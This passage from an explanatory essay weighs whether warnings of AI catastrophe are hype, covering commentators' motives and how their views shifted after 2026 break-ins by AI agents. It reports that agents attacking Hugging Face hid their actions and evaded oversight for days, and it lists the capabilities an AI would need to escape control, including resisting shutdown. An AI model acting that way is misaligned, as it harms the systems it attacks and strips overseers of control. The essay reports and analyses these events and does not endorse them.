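Ng said in September that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the AI boom, apparently for publicity and to shape regulation, and that the new warnings probably had similar purposes. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the arguments "sci-fi" and adds in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that they help the leading laboratories recruit certain kinds of people. Ball argues in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that enthusiasts and doomsayers both advertise the technology's great power.

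These motives are believable. A company gains if customers think its product is almost too powerful to sell, and large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. But fear is a risky form of advertising, because it can lead governments to restrict the product. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of what they sold.

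The concern is also older than the products of today's AI companies. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces it to at least 2014, when Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers warned about highly capable systems. Coxon aimed the accusation at those companies.

People on the other side also have financial interests. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Barnett and colleagues sell AI products. Bias may also come from outside companies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers distrust a survey about AI risk because of how it framed its questions and its funding links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

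A motive can't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't share it. Much of the case for premise 2 comes from companies' own records, and people who distrust Anthropic should give less weight to the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's public report. They have less reason to distrust METR's time horizons, which come from tests METR runs itself.

### The label since the break-ins

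In 2023 Andreessen dismissed the whole idea of AI systems acting against people. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Ng accepted the danger from AI's hacking abilities and called only extinction "science fiction". Live Science's article from the same month says that people are right to worry about the theoretical dangers of superintelligence, but that disappointment will probably be the greater problem. These are different writers, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed position, and Guerrero-Saade's dismissal is as blunt as Andreessen's.

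Others have become more alarmed, or more open about their alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable". In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

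Some writers use the phrase "science fiction" for outcomes they take seriously. *Where We Are Headed*, an essay on AI policy that predates the break-ins, predicts that AI agents will lead to "bizarre, and indeed science fiction, places" within a decade or two. It treats this as a reason to plan, starting with what agents will do to ordinary companies.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (9 September 2026) gives a more useful way to compare present systems with those in films. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did some of this for a few days, but that isn't evidence that they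 could have followed a plan for a year.
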